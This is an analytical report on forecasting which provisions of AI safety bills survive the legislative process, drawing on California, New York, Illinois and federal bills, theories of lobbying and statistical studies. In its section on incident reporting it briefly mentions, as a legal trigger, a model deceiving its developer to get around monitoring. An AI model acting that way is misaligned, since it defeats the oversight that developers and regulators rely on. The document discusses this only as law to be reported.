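# Forecasting Which AI Safety Provisions Survive the Legislative Process

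## The parts of an AI safety bill and the stages at which they change

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that addresses the risk that advanced AI systems will cause serious harm. Most recent bills cover frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems, and the few companies that train them. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026, but Congress has not passed one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers some of the same subjects and many others.

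An AI safety bill is made up of provisions, which are requirements or powers that can be separated from one another. For example, one provision requires companies to publish documents and another lets the attorney general sue them, and legislators can cut or soften either without changing the other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state bills "tend to shed their most controversial provisions" and become more alike as they move through the legislature. Forecasting which provisions will be cut, and which will stay in name but lose their force, requires terms for the parts of a bill and some knowledge of when its text can change.

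### What a bill contains

The most demanding provision is usually the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent a stated kind of harm. Courts judge compliance by a company's conduct, not its paperwork. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included such a duty. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with rivals' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors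 was conclusive, so a company could have followed its plan exactly and still lost because the plan was poor.

A safety framework is a published document on how a developer identifies and manages catastrophic risk. California's enacted law, SB 53, requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it handles models it uses only in-house. According to the official bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, which leaves the answers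 up to the company.

A model report covers a single model, unlike the framework, which covers the whole company. In California, a developer must publish basic facts with each new frontier model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

An assessment is a documented study of a system's risks, usually done by the company itself. SB 1047 would have required developers to check before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. But *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill now before Congress, uses "assessment" to mean a review by a licensed outside body.

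That kind of outside check is a third-party audit, and there are two kinds. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company did what its framework and the statute require. Illinois is the first state to require one every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether the framework itself is adequate. The FRONTIER Act includes compliance audits for large developers and adequacy audits for very large ones only (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). A company that promised an hour of testing and did it has a decent case for passing a compliance audit but should fail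 an adequacy audit.

Incident reporting provisions require a developer to tell a government body about specified safety failures within a set time. Under California's SB 53, one such failure is a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Whistleblower protection covers cases where the company does not report a danger. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that the New York law has no equivalent protection.

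In all three states, the attorney general enforces these provisions and can seek civil penalties in court. California's cap is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 tied the fine to the cost of the computing power used in training. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of that cost the first time and 30 percent after that. For a $100 million training run, the smallest that bill covered, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million.

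A private right of action lets a harmed person sue under the statute without waiting for an official to act. For example, if an AI-run cyberattack took down a hospital's systems, the hospital could sue the developer for violating the statute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly creates no such right, but it does not affect claims that existing law allows.

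An emergency order lets the government suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce this power. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, the developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. SB 1047's "full shutdown" clause required developers to build an off switch but gave the state no new power to use it.

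Preemption differs from a bill's other provisions because it acts on other laws, letting a higher level of government override the rules of a lower one. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot write its own rules. At the federal level, a "floor" allows stricter state laws, while a "ceiling" overrides them. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic frontier risks. A narrower preemption clause leaves more safety law in force, so a forecaster has to treat any "weakening" of the clause as a strengthening of safety law.

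Definitions of scope are easy to overlook, but they can matter more than any single clause. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and put the heavier duties on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the computing threshold as of May 2026 and about fifteen in the band just below it. Changing that threshold changes the reach of every duty in the bill, even if the wording of the duties stays the same.

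### Where the text changes

An AI safety bill starts changing before it is introduced. Legislators draft with outside groups, and in California those groups can be formal sponsors. SB 53 had three, all advocacy organizations. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. The official record will not list anything cut between that draft and the introduced bill as an amendment.

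The bill then goes to a committee, a small group of legislators that holds hearings and can rewrite the text before the full chamber considers it. Committees can add provisions as well as remove them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* lists third-party audits beginning in 2028 among its proposed amendments. A year later, amendments to SB 53 in the same committee required more disclosure about dangerous capabilities but exempted developers with revenue under $100 million.

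On the floor, the whole chamber can amend the bill again before voting on it. The second chamber repeats the process and can change what the first one passed. SB 53 passed the California Senate 37 to 0, but the Assembly then rewrote it on September 5, 2025, and among other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

When the two chambers pass different texts, they must reconcile the differences. In California, the first chamber votes on whether to accept the second chamber's changes. LegiScan's tracking record, *CA SB53* (2025), shows that the Senate accepted them 29 to 8 on September 13. In Congress, the chambers can send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. Either way, a provision that one chamber approved can be removed late in the process, with little debate.

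The governor or president then signs or vetoes the bill. New York has a third option, the chapter amendment, which matters a good deal for AI law. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), by the New York watchdog group Reinvent Albany, explains that the governor signs the bill in exchange for the legislature's agreement to pass a second bill changing it, usually between January and March. The talks are closed to the public and the agreement is informal, though the group knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed. The changes range from correcting typing errors to removing most of the bill's substance. The original bill is the law until the second one takes effect.

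Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with a memorandum objecting to "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendment, which repealed the whole article the legislature had passed and replaced it with a new one. The original law was on the books for the fourteen weeks in between, although everyone involved had already agreed to replace it.

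In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle their own version. A provision might therefore start in any of three texts. Negotiators for the three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues, and the Parliament and Council vote on the result.

Drafting often continues after enactment because legislatures leave detail to agencies. The amended RAISE Act, for example, gives New York's Department of Financial Services power to make rules. Detail added later can strengthen a law's requirements as well as weaken them. The EU AI Act does not require outside evaluation of the most powerful models. CSIS reports that the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells out how companies can meet the Act's broad duties, does require it unless the model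 resembles one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

Finally, legislators can postpone or repeal a duty after enactment but before it begins. New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later. Companies have good reason to keep lobbying before the duties begin.

### Six outcomes for one clause

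A yes-or-no definition of survival is too coarse, because six things can happen to a clause like this invented one: "Beginning January 1, 2028, a large developer shall each year hire an independent auditor to check whether it has followed its safety framework, and shall publish the auditor's report."

| Code | What the later text contains |
|---|---|
| Intact | The same duty, perhaps with a new section number |
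| Diluted | An audit every three years, with a confidential summary to a state agency |
| Delayed | The same duty, beginning January 1, 2031 |
| Removed | No duty to hire an auditor |
| Strengthened | The auditor must also judge whether the framework is good enough |
| Added | This clause, where the earlier text had no audit duty |

Delay is ordinarily a kind of dilution, but the coding separates the two because a delayed duty may still take effect in full. "Delayed" therefore applies only where nothing but the date was weakened. A clause that is both later and narrower counts as diluted. A clause that is strengthened in one respect and weakened in another, such as a stricter audit for fewer companies, gets a code for each change.

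Some provisions are hard to code as either "diluted" or "removed". SB 53, for example, dropped its audit requirement but ended up making developers disclose whether they use auditors. The final law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, so the fair code for the audit provision is "removed", and the disclosure requirement counts as a small, separate provision. Coding the audit provision as "diluted" would overstate how well audit requirements survive. For the same reason, it helps to keep two survival rates. The loose rate counts every provision that survives at least in part, and the strict rate counts only those that survive intact or stronger.

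### Which text to count from

Each of these codes compares two texts, and the result can depend on which earlier text is used as the baseline. CSIS found that SB 53 had no audit duty at first, had one from July 2025, and had none in the final text. The legislature therefore removed the audit duty if the baseline is the July version, but made no change if it is the first draft. SB 1047 has even more possible baselines, since LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22, 2024 alone.

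A bill's survival rate can vary widely depending on which version the count starts from. Suppose a first draft has ten provisions. Committees remove four and add two, so eight pass. The governor agrees to sign only if two more of the original ten are removed, which leaves six in the law. The survival rate is 40 percent (four of ten) from the first draft, 75 percent (six of eight) from the passed text, and 100 percent (six of six) from the enacted text, at least until an agency or a later legislature alters a provision.

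The best baseline depends on which changes are being measured. Comparing against the first draft shows the total change, but sponsors may pad that draft with clauses they expect to trade away, so the comparison can overstate how much the process removed. The passed text is the baseline for the governor's changes, and the enacted text is the baseline for later changes through agency rules, postponements and repeal. New York's RAISE Act formally became law in December and changed in March, but Hochul signed it on the understanding that the change would follow. It therefore makes more sense to treat the March version as the enacted text and its changes as part of the signing stage.

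### Whether a law passes, and what is in it

A forecast about a provision combines two questions: will any law pass, and what will it contain if one does? In symbols,

P(provision becomes law) = P(a law passes) × P(provision is in it, given that a law passes).

As an invented example, if a federal law has a 30 percent chance of passing, and a law that passes has an 80 percent chance of including incident reporting, then incident reporting has a 24 percent chance of becoming federal law. A private right of action with a 5 percent chance of inclusion has a 1.5 percent chance. When several bills compete, a forecaster multiplies each bill's chance of being the one that passes by the chance that it would include the provision, then adds the results.

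The two factors draw on different evidence. Most bills fail for reasons that have little to do with any one clause, such as a crowded calendar. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That bears heavily on whether a bill will pass, but hardly at all on whether a given clause will stay in it. The factors are not independent, though, because sponsors give up contested clauses to win votes. The version most likely to pass may well be the one with the fewest provisions.

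Treating a bill's failure as the failure of each of its provisions is most misleading when the bill is vetoed. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 blocked both its incident-reporting clause and its duty of care, but within a year California had enacted incident reporting without the duty of care.

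## Theories of why some provisions are weakened and others are not

Several theories of lawmaking could explain why incident reporting fared better in California than the duty of care. Most predate AI law by decades and are about whole industries or statutes, so applying them to a single clause takes some inference.

### Who has a reason to lobby

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups usually don't act together on a shared interest, because each member gets the benefit whether or not they contributed. Small groups are more likely to act. In some, which Olson called "privileged", a single member gains enough to provide the benefit alone. Most industries contain only a few firms, which helps explain why 825 of the 1,247 organizations in a congressional lobbying index from the late 1940s represented business.

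The same logic explains why developers are more likely to fight one provision than another. Suppose five developers would each lose $20 million from one clause and $2 million from a second, and a successful campaign against either clause costs $5 million. Any one developer would pay for the first campaign by itself. None would pay for the second alone, so although together they would save $10 million, they would first have to agree on how to split the cost. Both clauses protect millions of people, but hardly any of them has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist.

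Olson thought an industry is strongest on questions that matter mainly to itself, where it is often the only organized force. It is weaker on broad national questions, where it faces unions and other large organizations. Business as a whole is also too big a group to organize well.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler went further, arguing that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" for its own benefit. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Organized interests shaped these limits, a detail few voters would look up. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and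 where rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to railroads.

Stigler also expected organized opponents to weaken or delay laws they could not stop. Veterinarians, whose customers are livestock farmers, got licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock. His statistics on licensing were shaky, as he admitted. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses.

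The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought theories of this kind were misguided and sent students into government agencies to test them, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. His own scheme sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The third column below comes from a Stanford teaching sheet, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, and the last column applies the scheme to AI.

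| Benefits and costs | Wilson's term | Standard example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many gain, few pay | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | Duty of care |
| Few gain, many pay | Client politics | River and harbor projects | Federal ceiling on state AI laws |
| Few gain, few pay | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | Mandatory third-party audits |
| Many gain, many pay | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | Taxpayer-funded safety research |

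An AI safety bill as a whole belongs in the first row. Laws of that kind pass when a political entrepreneur, such as a determined legislator, rouses the public, often after a scandal. But some clauses benefit groups that then have a reason to lobby for them. An audit mandate gives auditors paying customers, and a right to sue brings plaintiffs' lawyers business. Lawyers are already well organized but AI auditors are not, so audit mandates may become easier to defend once a few states have required audits and an auditing industry has grown up.

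### Who is watching, and who must agree

Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 even though the millions of people who wanted clean air each stood to gain only a little from it, while a few well-organized companies would pay. The political scientist Melnick takes up the corollary of Olson's theory that, if only organized groups mattered, there would be very little environmental law.

Public attention is another factor. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper built a theory of "quiet politics" around salience, which he defines as an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other issues (quoted in Understanding Society's *Quiet politics*, 2011). When salience is low, legislators and reporters defer to managers' expertise and business usually gets what it wants, but as salience rises, business becomes just one of many groups with influence. *Quiet Politics and the power of business*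 (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes how executive pay in Switzerland became a salient issue after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001. A ballot initiative to restrain pay passed in 2013 with 67.9 percent of the vote, despite opposition from business.

Public attention can also split an industry. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) cites British bank reform after the financial crisis. Once large banks saw that tough rules were coming, each fought over the details that affected its own structure. But a public fight does not guarantee a strict law. German banks campaigned publicly against European capital requirements by warning that small businesses would lose credit, and got looser rules.

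An AI bill can draw wide public attention even when its individual clauses draw little. Many voters have a view on whether AI companies should have to prevent disasters, but very few have one on how many computing operations make a model "frontier", or whether a fine should stop at $1 million or $10 million. Quiet politics therefore predicts that the best-known provisions will keep their names while negotiators weaken their definitions, thresholds and penalties, particularly in closed talks like those over New York's chapter amendments.

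However much the public cares about a bill, the people with the power to block it must still accept it. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis, another political scientist, gives that name to the people who must agree to any change in the status quo. He argues that large changes become harder as veto players multiply or their views move further apart.

A simple example shows how this produces dilution. Suppose strictness runs from 0, which is current law, to 10. The legislature's ideal is 8, the governor's is 2, and each prefers whichever outcome is closer to their ideal. The governor would veto a bill at 8 because it is six points from her ideal, while current law is two points away. The strictest bill the legislature can get her to sign is just under 4. Real bills have many clauses, though, so sponsors can choose which ones to give up. The best clause to give up is one that the governor strongly opposes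 and the sponsors can do without.

The law is hard to weaken after it passes for the same reason. Once it is near 4, a governor who wants to lower it to 2 needs the consent of a legislature that would rather raise it. Repealing a provision normally requires the agreement of every veto player, even though any one of them could have kept it out of the law.

### Companies that want rules

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal agency that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because bars are their competition.

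One reason an established company might act as a bootlegger is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of smaller competitors' revenue. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: large firms can afford drug approval far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank bank rules of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. A disclosure duty that costs $2 million would take 0.4 percent of a $500 million company revenue and 0.002 percent of a $100 billion one. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) extends the argument to AI and predicts that technology-specific statutes will entrench the largest companies.

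The state frontier laws fit this theory poorly. Their heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so startups below that line bear none of those costs. Stigler's article better predicts these exemptions for small developers. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that oil import quotas in 1959 gave the smallest refineries 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Because startups are exempt, a leading AI company can use the heavier duties to burden only other large companies with weaker safety practices.

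Yandle also argued that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave fewer chances to make a mistake. If so, regulators should be much more comfortable enforcing a 15-day reporting deadline than judging whether a safety framework is good enough.

### Why legislatures choose private suits

Provisions that allow private suits have sometimes survived in American law, even though they look like the ones business would always remove first. Farhang (2011), in *Litigation and Reform*, argues that Congress relies on private enforcement when it does not trust the executive branch to enforce a law. Private parties filed about 97 percent of the 1.6 million suits brought over the preceding decade to enforce federal laws.

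The job discrimination title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 at first did not provide for private suits. Its liberal sponsors wanted a strong agency that could issue orders to employers. Conservative Republicans, whose votes the bill needed, feared such an agency in the hands of a Democratic administration, so they stripped the agency of its powers and substituted private suits. The liberals thought this gutted the title. They obtained a clause making losing defendants pay the plaintiff's lawyer, and in the early 1970s job discrimination suits rose from about 400 a year to about 4,000. The Reagan administration later tried to cut back private enforcement of federal law and failed.

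The fee clause mattered because Americans normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. Without it, a worker with a $30,000 claim and a $100,000 legal bill would lose money by suing, even after winning. A legislature can therefore make private suits impractical by removing the fee clause while keeping the right to sue, and a forecaster should code that removal as dilution.

Party positions on private suits have also shifted. *A New (Republican) Litigation State?* (Burbank and Farhang, 2021) sampled bills introduced in Congress between 1989 and 2018 that combined private suits with fee awards for winning plaintiffs. In the last four years of that period, Republicans supported such bills about as often as Democrats did, mainly on subjects such as abortion, guns and religion. They remained far more likely to oppose private suits that enforce business regulation. If this carries over to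 AI, a right to sue should do worse in a bill about developers' safety practices than in one that social conservatives see as their own.

### What makes a provision fragile

Together, the theories suggest four features that put a provision at risk. One is open-ended liability, where neither the required conduct nor the size of a judgment has a clear limit. A broader version is any cost whose upper limit a company cannot predict. For example, an emergency order might keep a model off the market for a week or a year.

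A provision may also be enforced by someone the company cannot bargain with. A company can negotiate with an agency or attorney general it deals with for years, but settling with one private plaintiff does not stop the next from suing. Farhang describes private enforcement as "decentralized armies of private lawyers, guided by market incentives". Finally, a provision may depend on standards that do not exist yet. An auditor cannot easily certify that a framework is adequate if experts disagree about what adequate means. The lack of standards gives opponents a respectable argument for waiting, so it should lead to delay more often than the other three do.

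Three other features should protect a provision. The strongest may be codifying what leading companies already do. Several of them published safety frameworks before any state required it, so the duty cost them little and put pressure on competitors that had not. A low, predictable cost helps because, as in the example of the five developers, no company has enough at stake to fight alone. Identifiable victims help because they or their families can testify and attract reporters, as parents have when a child came to harm after using a chatbot. Provisions aimed at future catastrophes lack this advantage.

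To see how much the kind of cost matters, take a company facing two clauses. A disclosure duty costs it $2 million for certain. A liability clause brings a 1 percent chance of a $2 billion judgment and otherwise costs nothing. With *p* as the probability of a judgment and *L* as its size, the liability clause has

expected cost = *pL* = 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)*L*² = 0.01 × 0.99 × ($2 billion)² = 3.96 × 10¹⁶ squared dollars.

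The standard deviation is about $199 million. The disclosure duty has an expected cost of $2 million and a standard deviation of zero.

The company should lobby harder against the liability clause. If its chance of success is the same for both provisions, it can justify spending ten times as much against the liability clause as against the other, even if it cares only about expected cost. Most managers also dislike the risk itself. A manager who would pay $40 million to insure against the judgment could justify spending twenty times as much. If the chance of a judgment were 0.1 percent, the two provisions would have the same expected cost, but a cautious company would still lobby harder against the liability clause.

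The 1 percent has to be the *extra* risk that the statute creates, since people can already sue under ordinary injury law. A company worth $500 million would go bankrupt before it lost $2 billion, so its expected cost is at most $5 million. Liability is therefore a larger threat in dollars to the biggest companies, whereas the disclosure duty costs every company the same. If damages are capped at $100 million, the expected cost of liability falls to $1 million, which is less than the cost of disclosure. Sponsors who want to keep some liability in a bill thus have good reason to offer a cap before opponents demand that liability be removed.

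Applied to the usual parts of an AI safety bill, these features give a rough ordering:

| Provision | Most important features | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Private suits | Uncapped damages; many independent enforcers | Removed |
| Duty of care | Open-ended liability; no settled standard of care | Removed, or replaced by a duty to publish |
| Adequacy audit | Missing standards | Removed or delayed |
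| Emergency order | Cost impossible to bound | Diluted by hearings and high legal tests |
| Compliance audit | Bounded cost, but few auditors | Delayed or diluted |
| Incident reporting | Low cost; simple to enforce | Kept, with narrower definitions |
| Whistleblower protection | Identifiable beneficiaries; low cost | Kept |
| Framework and model report | Leading companies already do it | Kept |
| Federal ceiling | Large gain for a few firms; organized opposition from states | Narrowed |

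### Do large companies resist regulation or welcome it?

Stigler, Yandle and Dickinson give reasons why large companies might want regulation, while Olson and Wilson suggest there will be resistance when a few companies bear the cost. These views are easier to reconcile for single provisions than for whole bills, because the same company can welcome a disclosure duty that costs it almost nothing and fight a liability clause that could cost it billions. A company's endorsement of "regulation" is therefore weak evidence of its position on either provision.

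Even support for a particular clause is ambiguous. On the 0-to-10 scale, a company whose ideal is 1 will endorse a bill at 3 if it otherwise expects a law at 6, but will oppose the same bill if it otherwise expects no law. Such a company endorses the bill only as the less bad option, so its support should fade once the threat of the stricter law goes away. A bootlegger, which profits from the rule, would defend it even then, as some of Yandle's industry representatives did.

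Amendments about scope can also help distinguish a company that wants a barrier against small competitors from one that simply dislikes the cost. The first should ask to lower the revenue threshold so that the duty covers those competitors. The second should ask for a weaker duty and care much less about who else has to comply. Small developers should lobby against the large companies if the duty is a real barrier, and alongside them if it is a general burden. Sincere concern about safety could also lead a company to ask for wider coverage, but support for a clause that costs the company more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

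Culpepper's theory also conflicts with the liability calculation over when a duty of care survives. If public attention weakens business, the duty should sometimes survive when the public is watching, despite its cost to companies. If the stakes for companies matter more, it should fall whether or not the public is watching. Comparing similar duties in child safety bills, where victims' families testify, and in frontier AI bills, where there are no such families yet, would help show which explanation is right.

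## Statistical studies of bills, amendments and lobbying

Political scientists have collected a lot of data on lawmaking, but most of it covers whole bills or disputes between lobbyists, and little of it covers single clauses. The data is a good starting point for forecasting whether a law will pass, but much weaker evidence about what the law will contain.

### How often bills pass

Members of Congress introduced 11,081 bills in 2009 and 2010 and enacted only 383 laws, about 3.5 percent, according to Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp's *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2014). Some laws only name a building or authorize a commemorative coin, so the rate for substantive bills may differ.

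State AI bills pass somewhat more often. *The State of State AI* (2025), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, covers 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Twenty of them had passed both chambers or become law, though some still needed a governor's signature. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports 159 state AI laws for 2025, as counted by the center Brennen directs at New York University. The totals differ eightfold because the two trackers use different rules for what counts as an AI law, so dividing one tracker's laws by the other's bills would produce a meaningless rate.

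| Bills | Introduced | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bills in Congress, 2009–10 | 11,081 | 383 | 3.5% |
| State bills on private-sector AI, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| State companion-chatbot bills, to July 1, 2026 | Over 100 | 14 | Under 14% |

States enacted AI laws slightly more slowly in 2026. By July 1, they had enacted 109, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states enacting any had fallen from 39 to 29. Ten of the states without a new AI law, including California, were still in session.

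Bills that get through one chamber have much better odds. In the Future of Privacy Forum's count for 2025, ten bills aimed at particular technologies passed fully and five more passed at least one chamber, compared with eight and nine for bills about liability and accountability. The completion rates, 67 and 47 percent, are only weak evidence that liability bills are harder to get through a second chamber, because the numbers are small, the categories overlap, and several of the "liability" bills protect companies. Utah's, for example, gives a defense in court to companies that follow certain governance practices.

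The Future of Privacy Forum found that lawmakers in 2025 moved away from requiring impact assessments and toward requiring disclosure, most often a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Brennen notes that in 2026 Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection from the California and New York frontier laws, leaving out risk assessments, incident reporting and audits. Under the theories of lobbying, both whistleblower protection and incident reporting seemed likely to survive, so Connecticut fits the prediction only for whistleblower protection.

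### Lobbying and the status quo

Lobbying for change usually fails. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 about 98 federal issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They then followed each issue for about four years. To get a random sample of issues, they asked lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, giving more weight to the busiest organizations. Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on six in ten after four.

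According to a summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference in lobbying success. Rich groups tend to face other rich groups, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The better-funded side won in six of the seven cases where it defended existing policy, and won some change in five of the twelve where it wanted change.

The researchers also estimated how much each factor shifted a side's chance of success after two years, holding the others constant:

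| Side | Change in circumstances | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | From relatively poor to relatively rich | 76% → 94% |
| Seeking change | From relatively poor to relatively rich | 17% → 32% |
| Defending existing policy | White House starts pushing for change | 88% → 29% |
| Seeking change | White House starts defending existing policy | 24% → 6% |

"Poor" and "rich" here mean the 20th and 80th percentiles of resources relative to opponents. The White House estimates are based on few cases, since the administration actively sought change on only 12 issues and defended existing policy on 18. Still, they suggest that forecasts of a federal AI safety law should give more weight to the president's position than to lobbying budgets.

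Who opposes business also seems to matter. Business won on nine of the eleven issues where it faced labor unions, but on only nine of the sixteen where it faced coalitions that included citizen groups. AI developers mostly face advocacy organizations, so the record against those coalitions is the better guide.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that, over four years, "significant" change was more than twice as common as "modest" change, and that in the significant cases the advocates usually got most or all of what they wanted. This may not contradict the idea that legislatures water laws down, because the study coded whole issues. A bill could lose its audit clause and have its fines halved and still count as a significant change. Advocates may also have dropped their boldest demands before the researchers interviewed them. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often individual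 clauses survive.

The advantage it found for existing policy fits Tsebelis's argument that a law is hard to weaken once it has passed. No member of Congress voted against the law requiring rules to reduce needle injuries in hospitals, and nobody later tried to repeal it. Agency decisions may be less secure. In 1997 the Interior Department's top lawyer limited mining companies to one ore-processing site per claim. By the end of 1999 the industry had won an exemption for one large mine, and after the 2000 election the new administration's appointees rescinded the limit.

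### Contributions and small amendments

Lobbyists may be able to influence a bill's wording even when they struggle to change the overall policy. In *Buying Amendments?*, McKay (2019) matched legislative text to requests in the written comments that nearly 900 groups sent to the Senate Finance Committee about health reform in 2009. Groups that made campaign contributions had more success, and the link was particularly strong for amendments that senators offered in committee. McKay argues that contributions work best when one legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity.

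Her conference paper *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* examines lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for members of that committee. Committee members were four times more likely to introduce these lobbyists' requests as amendments than requests from other lobbyists. But most of the donor-linked phrases never reached the bill, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. All this evidence comes from one committee and one bill, and groups may give money to senators who already agree with them.

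If the pattern holds for AI, contributions should affect definitions and exemptions more than prominent duties. A company that wants its own kind of model excluded from the definition of "frontier" seeks a private benefit that few reporters would notice, whereas removing a duty of care would benefit every developer and make the news. According to the Exeter summary, contributions also had more effect when legislators had no strong preference, and most legislators probably have no strong preference about computing thresholds.

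Contributions may also matter in close votes on whole bills. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* covers two decades of House votes and links narrowly passed bills to well-timed donations. It tests for a sudden jump in both vote totals and donations exactly at the number of votes a bill needs. Such a jump would be hard to explain if donors were only rewarding legislators they liked.

### Tracing clauses from one bill to another

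The study by Wilkerson and colleagues comes closest to following individual provisions. They divided every version of every bill from the 2009–10 Congress into sections, 119,704 in all, and searched for shared wording with an algorithm from genetics. It starts from ten matching words and works outward, raising the score for each character that agrees and lowering it for each that differs. Readers then judged 3,400 of the matches involving the Affordable Care Act, the health reform law of 2010, and the researchers used those judgments to decide how high a score had to be to count as a shared policy idea.

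Of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections in 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans, who all opposed the act, had sponsored about a quarter of the 204 bills. The act's bill number originally belonged to a six-page proposal on mortgages for service members, but the Senate replaced that text with 906 pages on health care.

A clause can therefore become law even if its original bill fails. Congress could, for example, put the FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting duty in a defense bill. Two defense authorization laws were among the 2009–10 laws that shared the most ideas with other bills. *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, an article on LegBranch, calls proposals enacted as part of other bills "hitchhikers" and suggests that their low visibility helps, because legislators are more likely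 to judge them on merit than on party advantage.

This method can't be used to measure what share of clauses survive, because it starts from enacted laws and works backward, so it doesn't count the clauses that disappeared. In testing, the algorithm found 97 percent of the true matches, but about a third of those it flagged were false, mostly standard legal language. The researchers then improved their filter for such language. However, they class reporting mandates and whistleblower protections as standard language, so the filter could remove two of the AI safety provisions most likely to survive.

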